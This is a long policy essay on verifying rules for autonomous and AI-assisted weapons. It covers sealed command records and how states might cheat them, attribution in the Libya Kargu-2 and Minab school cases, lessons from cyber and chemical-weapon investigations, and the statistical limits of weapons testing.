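A more careful army would put a real soldier at the controls. The drone could pick its target at 14:03:18, prompt the soldier to press the button, and fire at 14:03:24 whether or not the soldier pressed it. The times would be in the right order, but this only shows that the command could have caused the shot. Inspectors might ask for a demonstration in which the operator does nothing and the drone doesn't fire, but the army could load different software for the test, so the scheme can't counter this kind of cheating.

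### Unregistered weapons, lost links and swarms

A secret weapon without a glass box would leave no codes. Registration helps if someone finds the wreckage, because a missing glass box is itself a violation and nobody needs to work out what the software did. Investigators would still have to establish whose weapon it was. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests that outsiders could also look for drones that react faster than a human could or that cannot receive commands.

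Jamming can leave an honest army unable to prove that a human ordered an attack. If the enemy cuts the link after an operator gives the order, the control station's code never reaches the drone, and the records look the same as those of a drone that acted alone. Sending a first code with the order would solve part of this, but it would not show that the drone hit the target the operator had chosen, and a dishonest army could falsely blame jamming. A more basic difficulty is that armies want autonomy partly to do without the link, as Sauer points out in *Stepping back from the brink*. A treaty that required contact at the moment of the attack would remove one of these weapons' main advantages, however well the recorders worked.

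Many drones destroy themselves when they hit. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station just before impact, and that the station compute and store both codes. The treaty organisation would then lose its independent second recorder, since both codes would come from the same place. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for these weapons still need to be worked out. The number of drones is also a difficulty, as Kallenborn reports that Ukraine and Russia have both fielded more than a million. Altmann calls the extra cost negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons, which is plausible for a large reusable drone but much less so for a cheap one that flies once.

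The scheme can work even for swarms, because investigators can check whether there were enough operators to choose the targets. If an operator needs ten seconds to choose a target, 300 drones that strike separate targets within two minutes require 25 operators. If the records showed only two operators, each would have had to approve a target every 0.8 seconds. For Altmann, one sign that should prompt an investigation is a swarm that would need an unrealistic number of operators. But the calculation fails if the treaty allows one order to cover a whole group of targets. Gubrud and Altmann complained in 2013 that the Pentagon's directive defined selecting a target so loosely that an operator might only have to say "Go".

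### Approval without judgment

The scheme can at best show that a human gave an order, not that the human thought about it. Operators tend to trust automated systems too much, a habit researchers call automation bias.

On 28 February 2026, during American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in the city of Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, most of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that identified Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, as a likely cause. Maven had used old data that listed the school as a military compound, and according to the paper, the people involved deferred to the software. If Gubrud and Altmann's scheme had covered the strike, it would presumably have confirmed that a human ordered it.

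Gubrud and Altmann foresaw the problem and proposed stricter standards. Commanders would have to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and hold fire if they could not. The American commission rejected requiring explicit human approval for every step of an attack as "neither realistic nor desirable", and feared that such a requirement would push commanders towards less precise weapons. Better recorders would not resolve this disagreement over what the rule should be, but they would still be of some use, because a sealed record shows what the operators saw and how long they looked at it.

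This usefulness might also put governments off. Altmann expects that a state would hand over its records to demonstrate compliance. But a video that proves human control may also prove a war crime, in which case the state has a strong reason to claim that it lost the file. D therefore includes legal and political embarrassment as well as military secrets. The codes themselves could also do some harm, since a list of times shows when and how often a unit attacked.

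### Evidence that arrives too late

The scheme checks how armies use their weapons but not what the weapons can do, so a state could follow the rules in every small conflict while keeping autonomous software ready for a major war. The treaty organisation would receive the records of that war months after the first strikes, but p in the model includes only cheating that a state discovers in time to respond.

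Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons need large-scale development and testing, which would be difficult to hide. That may be true of a new kind of swarm, but it is less convincing for a small change to a drone that an army already flies every day, because the tests could pass for ordinary training. The two physicists consider their measures sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at targets of no strategic importance, and say that strategic weapons may require stronger ones. These records could therefore support a treaty to protect soldiers and civilians from machines that hunt people, but not one to prevent a surprise attack on missile bases.

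### Does the main problem lie in political will?

In 2013 Gubrud and Altmann called their proposal a "conceptual sketch", and a year later they said it had not received wide recognition. Other work did not go much further. *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), by the international expert panel iPRAW, set out challenges and possible solutions in four pages and expressly did not present a verification regime. In 2024 Altmann listed the glass boxes and their software among the things engineers still needed to develop, first in simulations and later, with government help, in hardware. He also called for a systematic study of cheating.

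Altmann argues that the main problem is political will because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks, the necessary software is widely used, and the cost is small. These are good reasons to think that the scheme would be easy to install, but they don't show that political will is the main problem. Nobody has studied cheating systematically, so Altmann cannot know that the scheme would catch a determined cheat.

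Altmann's claim may be true for other reasons. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although satellites and sensors did not get worse. Wan and colleagues infer that verification depends on a political condition, namely trust between states that feel highly vulnerable. These findings only partly support Altmann, because the inspectors of the 1990s mostly dealt with objects they could count or sample.

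The American commission, NSCAI, also opposed a ban because it predicted that Russian and Chinese promises would be empty, that a ban would mainly burden countries that obey the law, and that it would divide the United States from its allies. The first two predictions assume undetected cheating, so reliable verification would weaken them. But the commission also believed that autonomous weapons would bring large military benefits and might spare civilians, and a government that believes this has little to gain from a ban even if everyone complies. It did not rule out regulating specific types of weapon once compliance could be verified. In 2021, the United States seems to have faced both political and technical obstacles, and a working glass box would have removed only the technical ones.

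The same commission also proposed a remedy close to Gubrud and Altmann's, urging the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to explore weapons that produce "authenticatable records of operation", which inspectors could check when they suspected a violation. A trial would not need a treaty. Altmann suggests that states could begin voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes, and a single government could test the recorders on its own drones at modest cost.

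## Attribution: the 2020 drone attack in Libya

The drones used in Libya's civil war in 2020 carried no sealed records of the kind Gubrud and Altmann propose. A year later, UN investigators wrote that autonomous weapons had hunted down retreating soldiers there, and some news outlets reported that this might be the first killing by a machine that had selected its own target. Nobody has since shown publicly whether such a killing took place.

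Attributing such an attack involves three questions: which party carried it out, whether the weapon chose the target itself, and which person is responsible. In Libya it was fairly clear which side had attacked, but investigators could infer almost nothing from that about what the drone's software had done.

### What the UN panel wrote

The Security Council had appointed a Panel of Experts to monitor its arms embargo on Libya. The panel's report (United Nations, 2021) described how forces allied to the government in Tripoli, with Turkish weapons and advisers, drove back the army of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" then hunted down and "remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small loitering munition,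 a drone that waits in the air for a target, then dives into it and explodes. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, and had "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The word "or" leaves open the possibility that ordinary piloted drones made some or all of these attacks. "Remotely engaged" could also describe a weapon with a human at the controls. The remark about programming describes what the drone could do without a radio link, not what it did on a particular day. But a drone that merely homes in on a target its operator has marked does not need to "find" anything, so the panel probably believed that the weapon could search for targets on its own.

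The panel did not give the place, date or number of victims of any attack by a Kargu-2. Al-Monitor (2021) dated the drone's likely use to March 2020. But the panel gave 27 March as the day Libya's prime minister announced the offensive, and the only date it attached to the Kargu-2 was 27 May, when it identified the drone's transfer to Libya. The panel mentioned "significant casualties", but it was referring to Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems. A commentary in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* points out that the panel never stated outright that unsupervised robots killed people. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots was less careful in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, which treated the use of autonomous weapons as an established fact.

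### The panel's evidence

In a footnote, the panel cited confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, social media commentary and its own analysis. The footnote covers the whole account of how the war changed, so readers cannot tell which source, if any, supports the two sentences about autonomy. The panel also included an infographic about the Kargu-2 in an annex. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* adds that remnants of a Kargu-2 were found in Libya.

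The panel had much better evidence about the ship *Bana*, which it accused of carrying Turkish arms to Tripoli in January 2020. Three crew members had testified to the Italian authorities, photographs taken on board showed howitzers and anti-aircraft guns, and a fuel receipt placed the ship in Tripoli while its tracking signal was off.

The panel's mandate explains much of the difference. Its job was to find out who had broken the embargo, so it needed to know whether Turkey had sent the Kargu-2 to Libya, and it concluded that Turkey had. That finding did not depend on whether an operator was in control when the drone struck. Turkey could have helped to answer that question, but the panel complained that Turkey either did not respond to enquiries about arms supplies or sent no detailed information.

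Even the attacker's identity is only partly settled. The convoys belonged to Haftar, so the attack presumably came from the Tripoli government's side, but the panel did not say whether Libyans or Turks launched the drones. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), names the Tripoli government's forces as the attacker, whereas Live Science calls the matter unclear.

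### Turkey's reply

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacks on its own. He said an operator has to press a button and can still cancel the attack afterwards, according to The EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said there was "no possibility" of an autonomous attack because the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*). Both men had an obvious interest in denying it, and neither provided flight records as support, but the panel had not published any evidence for them to rebut.

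STM's advertising does not settle the matter either. In a video that STM (2025) showed at an arms fair, six Kargus detect a mock vehicle and a group of mock soldiers and divide the targets among themselves, but a 2025 video cannot show what software a drone was running in 2020. The company also calls a newer Kargu, which homes in on radio signals, "fully autonomous", yet reports that it struck "under operator control" in field tests. Evidently STM does not think "autonomous" rules out an operator.

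An operator may have steered the drone all the way to the target, or marked a truck on a screen and left the drone to finish the attack. Alternatively, the drone may have flown to an area and picked out a truck by itself. Only this last case would make it an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. The wreckage would probably look the same in all three cases. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey 'possibly behind world's first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone'* notes that the UN report does not establish which mode the drone was in.

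### Which evidence answers which question

| Evidence | Which party attacked? | Did the weapon choose the target? | Which person is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wreckage | Often, because parts and serial numbers lead to a maker and a buyer | It shows what the weapon could do, and more only if its memory survives | Hardly ever |
| Logs from the weapon or control station | Yes, if they are genuine | Yes, if they record the mode and the commands | Often, because they can show who logged in and who approved |
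| Radio traffic | Often, because receivers can locate a transmitter | Partly, since a late command suggests a human but silence has several causes | Sometimes, from voices and call signs |
| Video from outside | Often, from the type of weapon and the place | Rarely | Hardly ever |
| Written orders and witnesses | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, and usually better than any other source |

Most of this evidence is little help in determining whether the drone acted autonomously, as a hypothetical example shows. If an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that a Kargu-2 chose its own target, wreckage that looks the same either way leaves the estimate at 30%. The investigator then learns that radio monitors heard no commands before the strike. That might be true of 90% of autonomous attacks, but also of 30% of the others, because the enemy was jamming the link or the operator had already marked the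 target. With those figures, the estimate rises to 56%. An intelligence service might find that useful, but no court or treaty body could act on it.

The logs would settle the matter, but the attacker has them. Haftar's troops could have recovered some of the data only if they had captured a drone intact.

Even when a drone chose its own target, investigators still have to find out who was responsible. They would need orders and witnesses to establish who launched the drone, who decided where it could search, and who approved its software for use. In Libya, investigators did not publicly identify even the unit involved.

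### The school in Minab

The strike on the school in Minab, on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, presents the opposite difficulty. The US government has the records that would show how the school became a target, but had not published them by late October.

Outsiders could identify the attacker from physical evidence. According to Just Security, munitions experts found that images of the fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk cruise missile, a video showed a Tomahawk hitting the naval compound next door, and only the United States was known to use Tomahawks in this war. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American strike had hit the school, and counted 157 dead. American newspapers reported as early as March that a preliminary military inquiry had reached the same conclusion. Yet the Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration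 had neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings.

The dispute concerns Maven, software that combines satellite images and other intelligence to suggest targets to human planners. No one has suggested that the missile itself selected the school as its target. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with Maven's help, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's pace of one target every 86 seconds does not alone prove that humans failed to check, because 42 people working around the clock could give each of 1,000 targets an hour of attention, and analysts had prepared many of the targets long before.

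*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. They said the compound had probably been on a target list people had compiled over decades, and that analysts had missed new walls, a separate entrance and public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake.

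In October Bloomberg gave a different account, based on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review and summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Like the earlier reports about Maven, they blamed an outdated military record and too much trust in the software, here by some staff at Central Command, the headquarters running the war. They also said that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day and that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed it. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, gave his own opinion that a human had made the final decision.

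The two accounts differ less than their headlines suggest. People let a database go out of date, the software may have turned the old entry into a recommendation, and other people approved it. Further leaks fit this sequence. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored warnings in the targeting platform to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that the note never reached the people choosing targets because two systems were not connected.

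How much Maven's recommendation mattered remains disputed, and even a complete set of logs might not settle it, because logs cannot show whether an officer who approved a target would have rejected it if a colleague had proposed it instead of Maven. A rule that requires "meaningful" human judgment would also need a standard for how much attention is enough.

But the leaks also indicate that insiders could reconstruct much of what happened. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that when reporters asked in March whether AI had played a role, Central Command declined to comment because of the pending investigation. Bloomberg later reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections. The public therefore knows little about Minab largely because of a government's choice, whereas in Libya the evidence may never have reached anyone who wanted to publish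 it.

### How governments came to name hackers

Since about 2014 the United States and its allies have regularly accused foreign governments of cyber attacks, and have sometimes named individual officers. Such attacks once seemed at least as hard to attribute as drone strikes, because hackers can route an attack through computers in several countries and copy one another's tools. In 2010 William Lynn, the US deputy defence secretary, wrote that a computer virus, unlike a missile, generally doesn't come with a return address.

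Investigators attribute cyberattacks by combining many weak clues. They compare the malicious code with earlier attacks, trace the servers and email accounts the hackers used, and look at the hackers' working hours, language and choice of victims. One clue proves little, but hackers who run many operations reuse code and make mistakes. Intelligence services add what they learn from intercepted messages, informants and their own hacking. According to the New York Times, the United States was confident that North Korea had attacked Sony Pictures in 2014 partly because American spies had already broken into North Korean networks.

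The American case against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, shows how investigators can trace software to a person. In a complaint made public in 2018, the FBI linked the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disabled computers in British hospitals, to the Sony attack through shared code. It used about 100 search warrants to examine roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, some of them used from North Korean internet addresses. The accounts behind the attacks overlapped with accounts in Park's own name, which he had used while working for a North Korean front company in China.

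Attackers can also plant false clues. The program that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained data that pointed to North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky noticed that this data did not match the rest of the program and concluded that someone had forged it. In 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

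Even a government that knows who attacked it may keep quiet. In 2015 hackers stole the records of more than 21 million people from the US government's personnel office. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, but the administration decided not to accuse China formally. An accusation can reveal how the accuser knows, provoke retaliation and create pressure to respond. The accuser may also do the same kind of spying itself. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan concluded in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015) that "attribution is what states make of it". That is slightly overstated, since political will would not have helped the FBI without the email accounts, but public accusations are a poor measure of what governments know because governments choose whether to make them.

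### Chemical attacks in Syria

Investigators of chemical attacks in Syria had to work while the war was still going on, often without access to the sites. In 2013, UN inspectors confirmed that sarin, a nerve agent, had been used near Damascus, but their mandate did not allow them to say who was responsible. In August 2015, the Security Council, with Russia's vote, created a joint mechanism of the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify those responsible for such attacks.

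Over the next two years the mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and one sarin attack, and Islamic State for two mustard gas attacks. The sarin attack, on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, killed dozens of people. Investigators concluded from the crater that a bomb had fallen from the air, and found that Syrian aircraft had been near the town at the time. The strongest evidence was that impurities in the sarin matched a precursor from Syria's stockpile. The OPCW could make this comparison because Syria had handed the stockpile over for destruction.

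Russia disputed the methods, complaining among other things that the investigators had not visited the town. It vetoed a renewal of the mechanism on 24 October 2017, two days before the report on Khan Shaykhun came out. It vetoed two more drafts in November, and the mandate expired. Some of the criticism was valid, since the investigators relied on samples that others had collected. But Russia was Syria's ally, and if it had wanted better investigations, it could have asked for better access instead of ending them.

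No country has a veto at the OPCW. In June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify users of chemical weapons in Syria, more than the two-thirds majority required. In its first four reports, published from 2020 to 2024, the team created to do this blamed the Syrian air force for attacks on Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma, and Islamic State for one on Marea. For two of the attacks on Ltamenah it identified the brigade and the airbase, although it could not fully establish the chain of command above them. The technical means of attribution had not changed much between the vetoes and the vote. A different voting rule allowed the states that wanted attribution to get it, although Syria and its allies could still reject the findings.

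### From the attacker to the machine

These successes are good evidence that investigators could identify the party behind most drone attacks, given time, access and a mandate. The case against Park suggests they may also help identify the person responsible. They help much less in determining whether a weapon chose its own target.

One reason is the physical evidence each kind of attack leaves. Sarin contains traces of the process used to make it, and hackers leave code and accounts on machines that investigators can search. The evidence of a drone's decision is mainly in its memory, which the explosion usually destroys, and in the attacker's own files.

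A second reason is that any use of sarin in war is illegal, whereas a drone strike on a military convoy is normally legal. Once investigators know who used sarin, they have also established a violation. But Turkey could have admitted that its forces struck Haftar's trucks and still denied that a machine had chosen the targets. Under a treaty that requires human control, investigators would have to prove both who attacked and that the attack lacked that control.

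Investigators of drone attacks could learn from cyber investigators, who study campaigns instead of single attacks. An army that uses thousands of autonomous drones will lose some intact, and the enemy can examine their processors and software. Spies may obtain manuals, training videos or orders that authorise the autonomous mode. Over months, this evidence could show convincingly that an army lets its drones choose targets, even if nobody could prove it for the drone that hit a particular truck. In the simple model, p would then be fairly high for routine cheating and low for a single attack. However, an accuser that published a stolen manual would reveal the theft to the enemy.

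States could also agree that a government is responsible for every strike by its weapons, whether a person or a program picked the target. Investigators would then need to establish only whose weapon it was and what it hit. But governments are already responsible for what their armed forces do, so such a rule would add little to the existing law that Russia calls sufficient. The states that want a treaty are asking for human control, and verifying that would require either the attacker's records or captured drones that happen to hold the evidence.

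## Testing an AI weapon before it is used

Flight records and captured drones can show what a weapon did only after it has struck. Armies also test weapons beforehand, partly to learn how often a weapon will attack the wrong target. But testing did not prevent the American Patriot air defence system from shooting down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

### The Patriot in Iraq

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a computer and missile launchers. The computer classifies each object on the radar by its speed, height and flight path, using rules that engineers wrote by hand. It can recommend a shot to the crew or, in automatic mode, fire by itself.

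In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the computer of a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen. The British board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the classification rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The aircraft's identification signal had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for communications equipment, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide. The army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not trained them to recognise false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

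On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot had fired at a Patriot battery after the plane's instruments warned of a hostile radar.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported on the system in 2005. It found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed the problem. It also criticised the system's largely automatic operation. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

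More testing would not have helped with the identification equipment, since the army already knew about the fault. The mismatch between the system and the war is a harder problem, because testers have to guess what the next war will look like.

### Thirty thousand trials

Suppose an army wants to show that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. To claim 95% confidence, the army needs enough trials that a weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have at most a 5% chance of getting through them all without a failure. That requires 0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be about 30,000. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed is three divided by the failure rate.

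| Trials | Failures | What the army can claim with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | Failures are rarer than 1 in 17 |
| 1,000 | 0 | Failures are rarer than 1 in 330 |
| 30,000 | 0 | Failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 | Failures are rarer than 1 in 6,300 |

After a single failure, the army would need about 47,000 trials in total to make its original claim.

Even 1 in 10,000 is not a very demanding standard for a weapon in mass use. An army that launched a million such drones would expect 100 wrong attacks. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, and ruling out that rate in advance would have taken some 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake. (Many of the sorties never came near a battery, so the rate per encounter was higher.)

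Simulation makes it practical to run many trials, but a simulator includes only the conditions its programmers thought of. The trials must also be independent. If testers run 300 scenarios 100 times each with trivial changes, they learn little more than they would from running each scenario once.

The result also holds only for conditions like those in the tests. A drone might never fail in clear air but attack the wrong target once in 50 missions in dust. It would pass 30,000 trials in clear air. If a tenth of its missions in the war took place in dust, it would fail once in 500 missions overall, which is 20 times the limit the army thought it had proved.

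### Learned systems, enemies and updates

Engineers can partly make up for missing trials by understanding how a weapon works. Anyone who read the Patriot's classification rules could have seen that they were broad. A system that learns from examples has no list of rules to read. Its designers often cannot tell which features of an image led it to label a vehicle a tank, so they cannot tell which untested conditions are similar enough to the tested ones for the results to apply.

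A weapon's average failure rate is less informative when there is an enemy, because the enemy will look for the conditions in which the weapon fails and then create them. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes an American trial in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching people by having Marines walk around it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the system undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree. A weakness like this might never appear in 30,000 ordinary trials, but an enemy who knows about it can make the system fail every time.

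Frequent software updates limit the time for testing. At 100 trials a day, 30,000 trials take 300 days. An army that updates its software every month can run only about 3,000 trials on each version, which would support a claim of 1 in 1,000. Testers can reuse earlier results when an update affects only one separate part, such as the radio. But retraining a learned system can change its behaviour on cases it used to get right, so the old results may no longer apply.

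Because testing before use has these limits, monitoring a weapon in service matters more. Without it, an army can't learn from the weapon's actual use, which is its only test in real conditions. *NPR's The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows (2026)* describes a survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Officials on six of the projects had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage.

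An earlier audit, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), compared the Pentagon's testing policies with the practices of leading companies, which test repeatedly during development, and made 13 recommendations. Repeated testing works better than one large test at the end for software that keeps changing. It finds faults sooner, but it does not reduce the number of trials needed to prove that a failure is rare.

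### Legal reviews under Article 36

Some existing rules depend on test results. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, requires states that study, develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Lawyers reviewing an ordinary bomb can use test data on how far it typically lands from its aim point. If the weapon is a drone that chooses targets, they need to know how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and in what terrain. Any uncertainty in the tests therefore carries over into the legal review. The lawyers also have to decide when an update changes an approved weapon enough to make it a new one.

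Each state conducts its own reviews, and the protocol does not require it to disclose them. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure. Article 36 can stop a conscientious government from fielding a weapon it does not understand, but it gives other governments no way to check that government's reviews.

### Directive 3000.09 and its revision

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is more specific. It requires realistic tests, including tests against an adversary who adapts, and more testing after the system is changed. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, the Arizona senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote that its procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, operate within a limited area and allow termination. According to the Department of Defense, senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and deployment unless a specific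 exemption applies. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so these officials decide how much evidence is enough.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. LawAI, a legal research institute, lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the 2026 defence act.

The presidential memorandum that ordered an update of the directive in June 2026 also required annual reviews after that to keep pace with the technology, CSIS notes. Gallego feared that a quick revision would leave less time for testing. The memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust and controllable, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026), and does not call for weaker standards. A Senate panel has also approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but the panel's approval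 does not make them law.

The 90 days allowed for the update ended on 3 September. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new directive since then, so the 2023 version is still the latest public text.

### The cuts to the test office

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had reached soldiers without adequate testing. The armed services run most of the tests, and the office independently assesses whether the tests are realistic and what the results mean.

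In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant functions that slowed weapons delivery, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office previously had 126 authorised civilian posts. A table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists only 89 for May 2025, falling to 30 in June and recovering to 45 by January 2026.

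The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Staff cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing or had ended. The office also lost its directorate for emerging technologies, and as of February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. Staff told the auditors that the services might use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

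GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults. It did not identify any weapon that had. Hegseth had accepted some risk of this kind in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that troops are in more danger if they wait for better weapons.

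### Reassuring a rival

An army that tests a weapon for its own purposes has full access to it and a strong reason to want accurate results, because a faulty weapon may kill its own soldiers. It can also keep the results secret. To rely on the test, a rival would need to see the results, agree on what counts as a failure, and have some evidence that the weapon in service runs the same software as the one tested.

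Suppose two armies each announce that their drones fail less than once in 10,000 attacks. If one counts a strike on an empty civilian truck as a failure and the other doesn't, the figures can't be compared directly. The armies could fix this by agreeing on what counts as a failure, but disclosure is a harder problem. An army that reveals its drone's poor results in dust has told the enemy when to attack. If it publishes only the average, the enemy can't tell whether the tests included dust. The details that would make the figure believable are also the most useful to an enemy, so in the simple model better evidence again raises D, the loss from disclosed secrets.

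Failures also make cheating harder to recognise. Suppose a treaty forbade autonomous attacks on people, and an army used a million drones that mistook a person for a vehicle once in 10,000 attacks. If each drone attacked once, a rival would see about 100 apparent violations. They could all be accidents, or a few could be deliberate. A rival that knew the true failure rate could at least judge whether 100 was more than expected.

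Armies sometimes disclose weaknesses. For decades the Pentagon's test office published unclassified annual reports on the performance of major weapons. Both Congress and foreign governments could read them. By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had removed all of the reports from the office's website, according to a letter from members of both armed services committees published by the U.S. Senate (2026). The members asked the Pentagon to restore the reports and to provide the analysis behind the decision to remove them.

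States can also share methods without sharing results. In 1962 an American official publicly described the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly so that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Rivals who fear an accidental war have a similar reason to want each other's AI weapons tested well. The United States could publish a good procedure for testing whether a naval drone mistakes a fishing boat for a warship, and would benefit if China used it, even if China never released the results.

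### An obstacle to rules or a reason for them?

Poor testing could prevent governments from agreeing on rules, because they cannot sensibly promise a level of performance they cannot measure. A treaty that allowed only "reliable" weapons would leave each army to certify its own, and other armies would have no reason to believe the certification. Fujimoto and Benz doubt AI arms control largely for this reason. If they are right, the references to predictability and reliability that the experts in Geneva dropped from their draft would have achieved little without an agreed way to measure either.

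Supporters of a treaty argue instead that armies should not use a weapon in a crowded city if nobody can show how it will behave there. This rule does not require measuring a failure rate. Limits on area, duration and type of target also make testing easier, because they reduce the range of conditions to test. A ship's defensive gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea for a few minutes needs far fewer tests than a drone that searches a city for a week.

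Civil aviation shows that strict rules are possible even where testing alone could never prove compliance. Regulators expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the calculation above, proving this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Regulators instead require backup systems, documented design and investigation of every accident. The comparison with AI weapons has limits. Aircraft manufacturers open their designs to the regulator, which no army will do for a rival, and much of the method works only if engineers can trace what each part of the software does.

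Armies have a serious argument against restraint, which is that a weapon only needs to do better than whatever they would otherwise use. If the alternative hit the wrong target once in 100 attacks, 300 trials without a failure would be enough to show an improvement under the conditions tested. Waiting can also leave troops without protection. The Patriots that killed three airmen also protected troops from ballistic missiles. Hegseth took this reasoning much further in January 2026, when he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

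The limits of testing are therefore a real obstacle to an agreement in which rivals certify to each other that their weapons rarely fail. They do not prevent restrictions on where, for how long and against what an army may use a weapon, and they strengthen the case for such restrictions. Compliance would still be hard to verify, but because of the problems with software and attribution, not the limits of testing.

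The American record gives little sign that poor testing keeps Washington from accepting rules. A government held back by poor testing should want to spend more on it, since testing needs no foreign consent and reveals no secrets. Instead, the Pentagon cut its independent test office, and NPR reports that its Responsible AI division had filled only three of ten authorised posts by February 2026. This evidence is indirect, because the cuts applied to weapons of every kind and Hegseth justified them by the need for speed rather than any view about treaties. It also covers only one country. Russia and China publish too little about their weapons testing for outsiders to make the same comparison.

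## The nuclear test ban: detection improved and the treaty is still not in force

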